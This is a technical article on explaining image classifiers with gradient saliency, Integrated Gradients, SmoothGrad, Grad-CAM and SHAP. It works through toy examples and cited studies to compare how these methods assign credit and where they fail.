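# Gradient saliency, SHAP and attribution entropy for image classifiers

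## What gradient saliency and SHAP each ask of a classifier

Gradient saliency and SHAP are two methods for explaining the decisions of an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "ship". Both assign every part of the picture a number for how much that part mattered to the decision. Attribution entropy condenses these numbers into one, which is low when a few parts of the picture hold most of the importance and high when many parts share it. Gradient saliency and SHAP measure different things, so whether a low entropy means that the classifier relies on little of the picture depends on what the method behind it measures.

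The two methods also have separate origins. Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) dates the idea to 1953 and describes it as central to cooperative game theory. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of photographs by the derivative of a neural network's score, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley's method as applied to a model's inputs. Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, but Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, and that within that form only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable.

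### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white (Farias and Ramakrishnan, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, 2024). A colour picture has three, for red, green and blue, so a photograph of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) uses colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten, one for each class it can recognise. Each output is called a class score, or logit, and has not yet been converted into a probability.

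In the lecture's example, a picture has four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, so the cat score is 0.2·56 − 0.5·231 + 0.1·24 + 2.0·2 + 1.1 = −96.8. With another set of weights, the dog score is 437.9, the highest of the three classes, so the classifier labels the picture "dog". A deep network computes many such weighted sums in layers, with nonlinear steps in between, but it also produces one score per class.

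The classifier turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Each probability therefore depends on the scores of all the classes. If the first score drops from 3.2 to 1.2 and the others stay the same, the probability of the second class rises from 0.87 to 0.98. This is a reason to explain the score rather than the probability. When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial pictures to suit a chosen class, they maximised the class score, because the probability can rise just from lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were visually weak.

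An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region of one image a number for its importance to one class score. The map depends on both the image and the class. In the four-pixel example, brightening the second pixel lowers the cat score, where its weight is −0.5, and raises the dog score, where its weight is 1.3.

### Two questions about one picture

Gradient saliency measures how the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a pixel with a large derivative as one that has to change very little to affect the score a lot. The calculation requires only the classifier and the image.

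SHAP divides the difference in a classifier's score between an image and a reference image among the image's pixels or regions. The reference image, or baseline, represents "nothing there" and might be black, blurred or an average of many pictures. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a baseline is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause.

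The two questions have different answers even for a plain weighted sum. In the cat score above, the fourth pixel has the largest weight, 2.0, so a small change there moves the score most. But that pixel is almost black, with a value of 2, so it adds only 4 points compared with a black picture. The second pixel has a weight of just −0.5 but a value of 231, so it subtracts 115.5 points. Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP credit in a weighted sum is the weight times the pixel's difference from its reference value. SHAP therefore ranks the second pixel first while the gradient ranks the fourth first, and neither ranking is wrong.

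Most classifiers are more than weighted sums, and there the answers can come apart further. Take a classifier that looks at four regions of a picture, each with a single brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes one class score:

f = 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4

The term min(x1 + x2, 1) is the smaller of x1 + x2 and 1, so once the combined brightness of the first two regions reaches 1, making them brighter doesn't raise the score. If the class is "bicycle", regions 1 and 2 might each contain a wheel, with one wheel raising the score as much as both. The image (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 4·1 + 2·1 + 2·0 = 6, and an all-black image scores 0.

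Dimming region 1 slightly, from 1 to 0.99, lowers x1 + x2 to 1.99, which is still above 1, so the score stays at 6. The same is true of region 2. Even blacking out one of the two regions has no effect, because the other is enough to keep the score at 6. Blacking out both lowers the score to 2, so two thirds of the score depends on the pair. The gradient is zero for both regions, which is correct for small changes. A method that divides the full 6-point difference between this image and the black one must assign those 4 points to regions 1 and 2. The reverse happens with region 4. It is already black, as it is in the reference image, so such a method gives it no credit, but brightening it would raise the score.

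Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a sum that levels off in the same way, and call the effect saturation. They criticize both gradients and methods that remove one input at a time, because under saturation both give zero to inputs that carry information. Sundararajan and colleagues turn this criticism into an axiom: if one input differs from its reference value and the output differs too, that input must get some credit. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as a single input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, compared with 0 at the reference x = 0, but the gradient is zero, so gradients violate the axiom. This is a fair objection to using a gradient to assign credit, but it doesn't apply to using one to find out what a small change would do, since zero is then the correct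 answer.

Some evidence suggests that SHAP divides credit much as people do. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who answered a set of questions and won money based on the best individual score. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right and won $5. The second man's score did not affect the payout, and a slightly higher one would not have either. Shapley's rule still gives him $2, and the first man $3, because the second man would have brought in $4 if the first had stayed away. When participants divided the money themselves, their answers matched SHAP much better than the two other methods tested. But this game had only three players and a rule everyone could understand, and people have no comparable intuition about the thousands of pixels in a photograph.

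Credit also depends on the reference the input is compared with. If the reference in the one-input example moves from 0 to 1, the input gets no credit, because the output is 1 there as well and there is no difference to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For white handwritten digits on black, they use an all-black image because black is the background. Most photographs have no such obvious reference. Some users average over many reference images. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish several more ways of treating a feature as absent, each of which produces what is called a Shapley value. They find that the results differ so much that it means little to call the Shapley value the unique correct method.

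### Reliance, faithfulness and the wish for one number

Feature reliance is how much a classifier's behaviour depends on a feature, as shown by changing it. It is a property of the classifier, and an attribution map is at best evidence of it. Writers often confuse reliance with attribution. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, describes Shapley values as attributing relevance to features "according to how the model relies on them".

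That description can fail even for a very simple model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a weighted sum to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, such as age and body mass index. Seven of the measurements ended up with zero weight, so the model does not rely on them. One common version of SHAP still gave them credit. It handles a missing measurement by averaging the model's predictions over patients who match on the measurements already known. A measurement with zero weight can still narrow down which patients match, and it gets credit for that. A version that replaces missing measurements with fixed reference values gave all seven zero credit. Whether a SHAP map reflects the model's reliance on a feature therefore depends on how the software removes features.

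Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches what the model does when the input changes. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) say that when a group of features is set to its reference values, the change in the model's output should be proportional to the sum of the group's attributions. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) gives a looser version, in which changing important features should change the prediction accordingly. However, the word has no settled meaning. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas in use and found papers that use the same term for different quantities, as well as papers that use different terms for the same quantity. Their own broader definition concerns whether an explanation captures the model's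 true decision-making process.

A claim that a map is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change to the input. In the four-region classifier, a map with zeros for regions 1 and 2 is right about the effect of dimming either one a little, but wrong by 4 points about the effect of blacking out both. There is also no known correct map to compare against. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a network that labelled a bowl of ramen "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One method highlighted some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted an egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either, and looking at the picture does not settle which.

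Even if the maps are good, they are unwieldy. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, each of which can have an attribution, so a test set of 10,000 such images can have over 30 million attributions for a single class. Comparing two methods or two classifiers across a whole test set requires a summary, and a natural candidate is a measure of how concentrated the importance is.

People want that summary for two easily confused purposes, one of which is readability. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a good explanation should use few features because people cannot process much information at once, and they propose using the entropy of a map's attributions to measure how far it falls short of this. Subhash and colleagues likewise define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, but note that in practice the formulas measure its size. In this literature, the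 idea that sparser maps are easier to read is more an assumption than a finding.

The other purpose is to learn whether the classifier relies on few features or many. This matters for deployment because a classifier that depends on one small patch of the picture is vulnerable when something covers that patch, while one that draws on many regions may still have enough evidence. The map alone is enough to judge readability, but a conclusion about the classifier also requires that the map be faithful and that large attributions correspond to large reliance across many images. Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed the entropy measure, did not claim that it supports such a conclusion. They describe learning which features a model relies on overall as a challenging problem and leave it to future work.

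## Computing a gradient saliency map

Computing a gradient saliency map requires a trained classifier, an image and one output to explain, usually the score of the class that the classifier ranks highest. A forward pass through the network produces the score. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure, called back-propagation, to compute how the error depends on the network's weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed, and the result is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues treat these derivatives as the weights of a weighted sum of pixel values, a much simpler classifier that approximates the network's score only for images that barely differ from the original.

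A colour image has three signed derivatives per pixel, which the user has to combine into one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, while Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, adds the absolute values. Suppose pixel A has derivatives of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and pixel B has 0.7, 0 and 0. Pixel B scores higher using the maximum (0.7 against 0.6), but pixel A scores higher using the sum (1.2 against 0.7).

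A positive derivative means that a higher pixel value raises the score. Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that MNIST's handwritten digits are always white, so a positive derivative counts as evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball gives positive derivatives if it is white on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a bright background, although it matters just as much in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they got clearer maps from the absolute values of the derivatives.

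Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers to output a certain class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so a good map had to highlight that pattern. Taking absolute values improved plain gradient maps on all three image datasets.

### Logit or probability

The backward pass can start from the class score (the logit) or from the probability, and the two starting points give different maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how they are related. For a class c with score z_c and probability p_c, and a pixel x:

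∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x)

The sum runs over all classes, so the formula takes the derivative for the class in question and subtracts the probability-weighted average of the derivatives for all classes. A pixel that raises all the scores equally therefore has no effect on the probability, however large its effect on each score.

With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two score derivatives. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the probability p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so saliency maps computed from the probability fade as the classifier becomes confident. Rescaling can make the pattern visible again, but noise may already have obscured it.

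The probability reflects the competition between classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, a coarser gradient method, by showing that a map computed from the probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes. If the logit map for "dog" also highlights a cat in the same photo, subtracting the map for "cat" can remove that highlight.

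A more basic objection to logits is that their saliency map can be changed into anything without changing the classifier's probabilities. Adding the same number g to every class score z leaves the probabilities unchanged, because e^(z + g) = e^g · e^z, and the factor e^g cancels when the classifier divides by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this number may vary from image to image, so it can be any function g(x) of the image. The new classifier gives every image the same probabilities as the old one and has the same training error, but the derivative of each score changes by the derivative of g.

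For example, the four-region classifier from the previous section has the score f = 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4, and its gradient at the image (1, 1, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 2, 2). Suppose f is the "bicycle" score in a classifier with several classes, and someone adds 10·x4 to every score. Region 4 is black in this image, so the scores don't change and "bicycle" still gets 6. But the gradient is now (0, 0, 2, 12), and region 4 dominates the map. Adding −2·x3 − 2·x4 to every score instead makes the gradient (0, 0, 0, 0), so the map is empty. All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. Methods that divide up a score difference have the same problem, since adding −2·x3 to every score removes region 3's entire contribution to f.

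*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) demonstrated the effect on a standard photograph classifier. Such a change distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits and left the maps computed from probabilities unchanged.

The argument proves that two classifiers can behave identically and still have different logit maps, but not that ordinary training produces a misleading g. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of normal networks look as sensible as they do. They hypothesize that the scores also encode, as a by-product, a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, and that the gradients look sensible when this model resembles real pictures. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, by training networks to strengthen or weaken the resemblance. Strengthening it made the gradients better at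 picking out unimportant pixels, and weakening it made them worse. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what the network has learned about how bicycles look, rather than how it tells bicycles from other things. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

Changing the output doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a small, high-frequency ripple to the training error can change its gradient drastically. For example, a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and an angular frequency of 10,000 changes the error by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 10.

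Practical advice conflicts on whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas favour logits for Grad-CAM, because fading gradients affect it, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients, which averages over many images and is less affected. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in tests with planted patterns. Grad-CAM located the pattern better from probabilities, while Integrated Gradients, its relatives and the plain gradient did better with logits. These measurements seem the better guide to where evidence lies in a picture, although a planted pattern is much simpler than the evidence in an ordinary photograph. The choice mattered less on datasets with more classes.

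Logits remain the usual choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use them as the output to explain throughout their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They also argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, so studies should report them. A user who worries about the shift can explain the difference between two class scores, because g cancels in the subtraction. Yang and colleagues found that, for Integrated Gradients, explaining a contrast between classes worked about as well as explaining a single output.

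### Saturation and noise

Even after the output to explain has been chosen, a gradient can be misleading in two ways. One is saturation. The four-region gradient (0, 0, 2, 2) is correct for small changes but does not show the 4 points that depend on regions 1 and 2 together. Explaining the logit avoids the saturation caused by converting scores into probabilities, but it does not avoid this saturation, which arises inside the network.

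Raw gradient maps of photographs are also noisy, with high values on pixels that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a small amount of random noise to a photograph, so little that the first and last versions looked identical and the network classified every version correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely between versions, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. This happens partly because most image networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient can jump where one linear piece meets the next. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients look more and more like white noise as plain networks get deeper, an effect known as shattering. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers.

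Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a saliency map might be central to the network's decision. Speckle is therefore not necessarily an error, and a map is not more accurate just because it looks cleaner.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value is the simplest attempt to fix saturation, but it fails because a zero derivative stays zero. In a plain weighted sum, the product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point for attribution. For the four-region image, the method gives (0, 0, 2, 0). Regions 1 and 2 are still zero, as they were in the plain gradient. Region 4 is now zero too, which is right if the map is meant to show what the bright regions contribute compared with black. However, the map no longer shows that the score is sensitive to region 4, which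 the plain gradient correctly showed.

Multiplying a saliency map by the image makes the map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the image. They also note that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up in the result. If black is 0, a black ball on a white background won't appear in the map.

Gradient times input also depends on how the software stores brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same outputs, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs. In the second encoding, the four-region image becomes (0, 0, 0, −1), and gradient times input is (0, 0, 0, −2). All the importance has moved from region 3 to region 4, although the picture and the classifier's behaviour are unchanged.

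### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, tackles the noise. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map M for every copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k M(x + noise_k)

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values balanced sharpness against structure, and that using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the results consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged this by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with.

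Averaging cancels fluctuations that point in different directions, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the image out of the flat area. In the four-region image, x1 + x2 is 2 and would have to fall below 1. With σ = 0.2, that happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000, so SmoothGrad still gives almost exactly (0, 0, 2, 2).

The noise also pushes half of the pixel values outside the valid range, because every region of this image is either fully black or fully white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such out-of-range values leave noise in almost every SmoothGrad map.

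### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the image instead of only at the image. It starts from a reference image x′, here black, and fades in the actual image x along a straight line. The attribution of pixel i is its total change in value times its average derivative along the way:

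IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

At α = 0 the image is the reference, and at α = 1 it is the input. For the four-region classifier, the path consists of the images (α, α, α, 0). During the first half of the path, x1 + x2 is below 1, so regions 1 and 2 each have a derivative of 4. During the second half, their derivative is 0. The average is 2 and each region brightens by 1, so each gets an attribution of 2. Region 3 has a derivative of 2 throughout and also gets 2. Region 4 has a derivative of 2 as well, but its brightness never changes, so it gets 0. The attributions (2, 2, 2, 0) add up to 6, which is the difference between the scores of the input and the black reference.

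This property is called completeness, and it holds for any network whose score is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. At each point on the path, the score's rate of change is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's rate of change times the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total difference in score between its two ends.

Completeness also helps check the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over m steps, and too few steps give the wrong answer. With a single step, the only gradient used is the one at the input, so IG from black is the same as gradient times input and gives (0, 0, 2, 0), which adds up to 2 instead of the correct 6. Five steps give (1.6, 1.6, 2, 0), a total of 5.2. Twenty-five steps give (1.92, 1.92, 2, 0), a total of 5.84, which is less than 3% off. Sundararajan and colleagues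 report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and recommend using more steps if the sum isn't close. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network.

Passing the check doesn't show that the credit went to the right regions. If region 1 brightens completely before region 2 starts, region 1 gets all 4 points and the result is (4, 0, 2, 0), which also adds up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a good reason to treat the bicycle's two wheels alike. But a reader could take the 2 points for each wheel to mean that blacking out one of them would lower the score by 2, when it wouldn't lower the score at all. IG also doesn't show that brightening region 4 would raise the score.

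Signs matter more in IG than in a plain gradient map, because completeness holds only if negative attributions stay negative. In a scan of a diseased retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative values inside the lesions and positive values around their edges, and they interpreted this as the network focusing on the boundaries. Taking absolute values would have removed this distinction. Yang and colleagues also kept the signs for IG in their main comparison.

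The result depends on the choice of reference image, as it does in SHAP. Averaging along the path removes only part of the noise. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that changes to an image too small to see can still alter an IG map drastically while the prediction stays the same.

### Grad-CAM and the cost of each method

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Image networks typically contain convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters and record on a grid how strongly each filter responds. Grad-CAM takes the grids of a late convolutional layer, often 7 by 7 cells each. It averages the derivative of the class score over each grid to get that filter's weight, sums the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. For a photograph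 of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The enlarged map looks smooth but is based on only 49 values.

Grad-CAM's grid can become useless on small pictures. Katakam tested pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, for which the grid was 3 by 3. In three of the four tasks, Grad-CAM's highest value never fell on the pixels that determined the class. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the four-region classifier because it has no convolutional layers.

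The methods differ widely in how many passes they need, where one pass means once forward and once backward through the network.

| Method | Passes per image | Result for (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | practically (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 20 to 300 | (2, 2, 2, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | 1, stopping early | not applicable |

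Combining methods multiplies the number of passes, so smoothing IG with 50 noisy copies and 200 steps per copy takes 10,000 passes. Running time grows more slowly than the number of passes, presumably because software can process many images at once. On an 18-layer network, Katakam measured 11 milliseconds per image for the plain gradient, 104 for SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 132 for IG with 50 steps.

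The extra passes don't always produce a better map. Katakam measured how well each map overlapped with the pixels that carried the signal, where 1 is a perfect match. When a small shape appeared at a random place and angle, IG scored 0.54 and the plain gradient 0.23. When the shape was multiplied into a noisy background, IG scored 0.05, slightly worse than a random map, and SmoothGrad scored 0.17.

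Researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with this older set. Katakam's comparison includes the plain gradient, IG, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Myana and colleagues use SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 copies, and IG with 200 steps from a black image, which they describe as standard practice. They also include three methods derived from IG. One blurs the image progressively instead of fading it to black, one steers the path away from steep gradients, and one weights pixels by their squared gradients.

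*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the plain gradient and a version of IG among its baselines, alongside methods that cover parts of the image and record the new output. Gu, Wang and colleagues say that gradient methods need little computation, but object that they require access to the inside of the network and don't directly measure how the output changes when a region of the image changes.

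## Computing SHAP values for an image

SHAP in its original form needs no gradients. The software covers parts of the image, records the class score of each partly covered version, and uses Shapley's rule to calculate from these scores how much each part contributed. The rule applies to any game in which every possible group of players has a known payoff.

Game theorists call such a group a coalition. If v(S) is the payoff of coalition S and the game has n players, the Shapley value of player i is:

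φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and ! denotes a factorial (3! = 3·2·1). The right bracket is the marginal contribution of player i, the amount by which the payoff rises when i joins S. If the players join one at a time, the left bracket is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum therefore equals the average amount that i adds on joining, taken over all those orders.

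This is the only rule with all four of these properties. The shares add up to what all the players win together (efficiency, also called completeness). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). If each payoff in one game is the sum of the corresponding payoffs in two others, each player's share in that game is the sum of their shares in the other two (linearity).

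Lundberg and Lee omitted symmetry because they considered it redundant given their own three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a counterexample. A method that adds the players in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in value has all three properties but isn't Shapley's rule. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by including a symmetry condition and proves that the solution is then unique.

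### Turning a picture into a game

The formula doesn't specify the players, what it means for a player to be absent, or the payoff. For an image, the players are pixels or regions. A classifier needs a complete image, so the software replaces each absent player with the corresponding pixels from a reference image. The payoff of a coalition is the class score of the resulting image, in which only the coalition's members keep their original pixels.

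The players are the four regions of the classifier f = 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4, the image is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the reference is black. The empty coalition is an all-black picture, which scores 0, and the full coalition is the image, which scores 6. Whichever of regions 1 and 2 joins first raises x1 + x2 from 0 to 1 and adds 4 points, and the other then adds nothing. Each joins first in 12 of the 24 possible orders, so each averages 2 points. Region 3 adds 2 points in every order, and region 4 adds none because it is black in both the image and the reference. The SHAP values are (2, 2, 2, 0), the same as the Integrated Gradients (IG) result from black.

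With a white reference, the SHAP values are (0, 0, 0, −2). Regions 1 to 3 are white in both the picture and the reference, so adding them doesn't change the score. Adding region 4 replaces white with black and lowers the score from 8 to 6. Both maps are correct, because each explains the difference between the picture's score of 6 and the score of its reference, which is 8 here and 0 for the other map.

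The payoff is usually the class score, but some users take the probability, which changes the credit. Suppose "bicycle" has a single rival class whose score is always 0. Bicycle scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 then correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.88, 0.982 and 0.998. Region 3 raises the probability a lot if it is added before both wheels (regions 1 and 2), but hardly at all once a wheel is present. The SHAP values become (0.18, 0.18, 0.14, 0), so the wheels now rank above region 3, which tied with them when the payoff was the class score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports larger disagreements in simple statistical models. The sign of a feature's credit and the top-ranked feature could both change depending on whether the explanation was for the probability, the log-odds or the yes-or-no decision.

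### Where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients part

SHAP and IG give the same values for the four-region image, but not in general. For example, they differ if we add the term 3·x1²·x2 to the classifier. In the image, where x1 and x2 are both 1, the term adds 3 points, but it adds nothing if either region is black. Whichever region is added second contributes all 3 points, so the Shapley values for this term are (1.5, 1.5). IG brightens both regions together. When their brightness is α, the derivative of the term is 6α² for region 1 and 3α² for region 2. Averaging these over the path gives IG values of (2, 1). For the whole classifier, SHAP gives (3.5, 3.5, 2, 0) and IG gives (4, 3, 2, 0), both of which add up to 9.

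SHAP uses only pictures in which each region is either fully black or exactly as in the image. Squaring x1 makes no difference in those pictures, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. IG also uses the grey pictures in between, where the score is more sensitive to region 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by dividing the brightening of each region into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. With m = 1 the result is the ordinary Shapley value, (1.5, 1.5) for the extra term. With m = 2 it is (1.75, 1.25), and as m grows it approaches IG's (2, 1). Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, ran a related experiment on a ring-shaped function of two inputs. SHAP's credit had a pattern aligned with the two axes, although the function looks the same in every direction. The pattern weakened when they revealed each input in several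 steps instead of one.

It is hard to settle by argument which division is fairer. The four classic properties single out one rule when players are either in or out, but infinitely many rules satisfy them once inputs can take values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi add axioms to make each method unique, and their sets for Shapley values and IG differ in only one axiom. The Shapley set requires that raising an input never lower its credit if the score never falls as that input rises. In its place, the IG set has the axiom that credit is proportional to the inputs if the score depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. For the cube of x1 + x2 with inputs 5 and 1, IG divides the 216 points into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley's rule gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG result "a bit more principled" here. But Shapley's all-or-nothing comparison seems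 better suited to asking what happens when an object covers part of a picture.

### Estimators that cover parts of the image

The Shapley formula uses the payoff of every coalition, and n players form 2^n coalitions. Four image regions require only 16 pictures, but twenty require about a million and fifty about 10^15. If every pixel were a player, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 players. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exact calculation is at least #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Image tools therefore estimate Shapley values or compute something related.

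Permutation sampling is the most direct estimator. The software draws a random order, starts from the reference image, reveals the players one at a time in that order and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and averages each player's changes. With n players, one order takes n + 1 evaluations of the classifier. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

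In the four-region classifier, each order gives region 1 either 4 points or none, so its estimate after 100 orders is typically off by 0.2. Ten orders are much less reliable. If region 1 comes first in seven of them, the result is (2.8, 1.2, 2, 0), and a split at least that uneven happens about a third of the time. The attributions add up to 6 for every order, so the completeness check can't detect too few orders here, although it can detect too few steps in IG. A safer check is to repeat the calculation with different random orders and see how much the map changes.

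KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions and build the composite picture for each.
2. Record the class score of every picture.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which players are present, with one coefficient per player.
4. Read off the coefficients as the SHAP values.

This works because of how the fit weights the coalitions. A coalition of s players out of n gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four players, coalitions of one or three players get a weight of 0.25 and those of two get 0.125. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the scores of the reference and the image exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that when the fit includes every coalition, the coefficients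 are the Shapley values. LIME, an older method that also fits a weighted sum to partly covered pictures, uses heuristic weights and generally gives different values.

The error comes from leaving out coalitions. With 50 regions, a sample of 1,024 coalitions covers about one in a trillion of those possible. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than the older sampling method for the same accuracy. For handwritten digits, they used 50,000 samples. KernelSHAP also forces the attributions to add up to the correct total, so here too the total can't be used to judge the sampling error.

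Both estimators usually assume that the players are independent. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff of a coalition as the average score over all pictures that match its visible parts. In practice, the software fills in the hidden parts without regard to what is visible, so half a bicycle may appear next to a black rectangle or a piece of another photograph.

PartitionSHAP saves evaluations by restricting which coalitions can occur. It arranges the pixels in a tree: it cuts the picture in half along its longer side, cuts each half again, and so on. To value a part of one half, it averages only two situations, one with the other half entirely visible and one with it entirely hidden, and it does the same at every level further down. Rashid and colleagues write this as a recursive formula. For a player i in T1, one half of a region T whose other half is T2, with Q the part of the picture outside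 T that is visible:

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ · Ω_i(Q ∪ T2, T1) + ½ · Ω_i(Q, T1)

When the recursion reaches a part that it doesn't divide further, it measures how much that part adds to the score and spreads the amount evenly over its pixels. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the results Owen values, or Winter values when the groups are nested. For a plain weighted sum, they equal the Shapley values, according to the SHAP library's documentation. The number of evaluations grows as 4^d with the depth d of the tree. For a balanced tree with n regions, this is n^2, compared with 2^n for exact Shapley values (SHAP's *Exact explainer* lists both figures). With 16 regions, that is on the order of 256 evaluations instead of 65,536.

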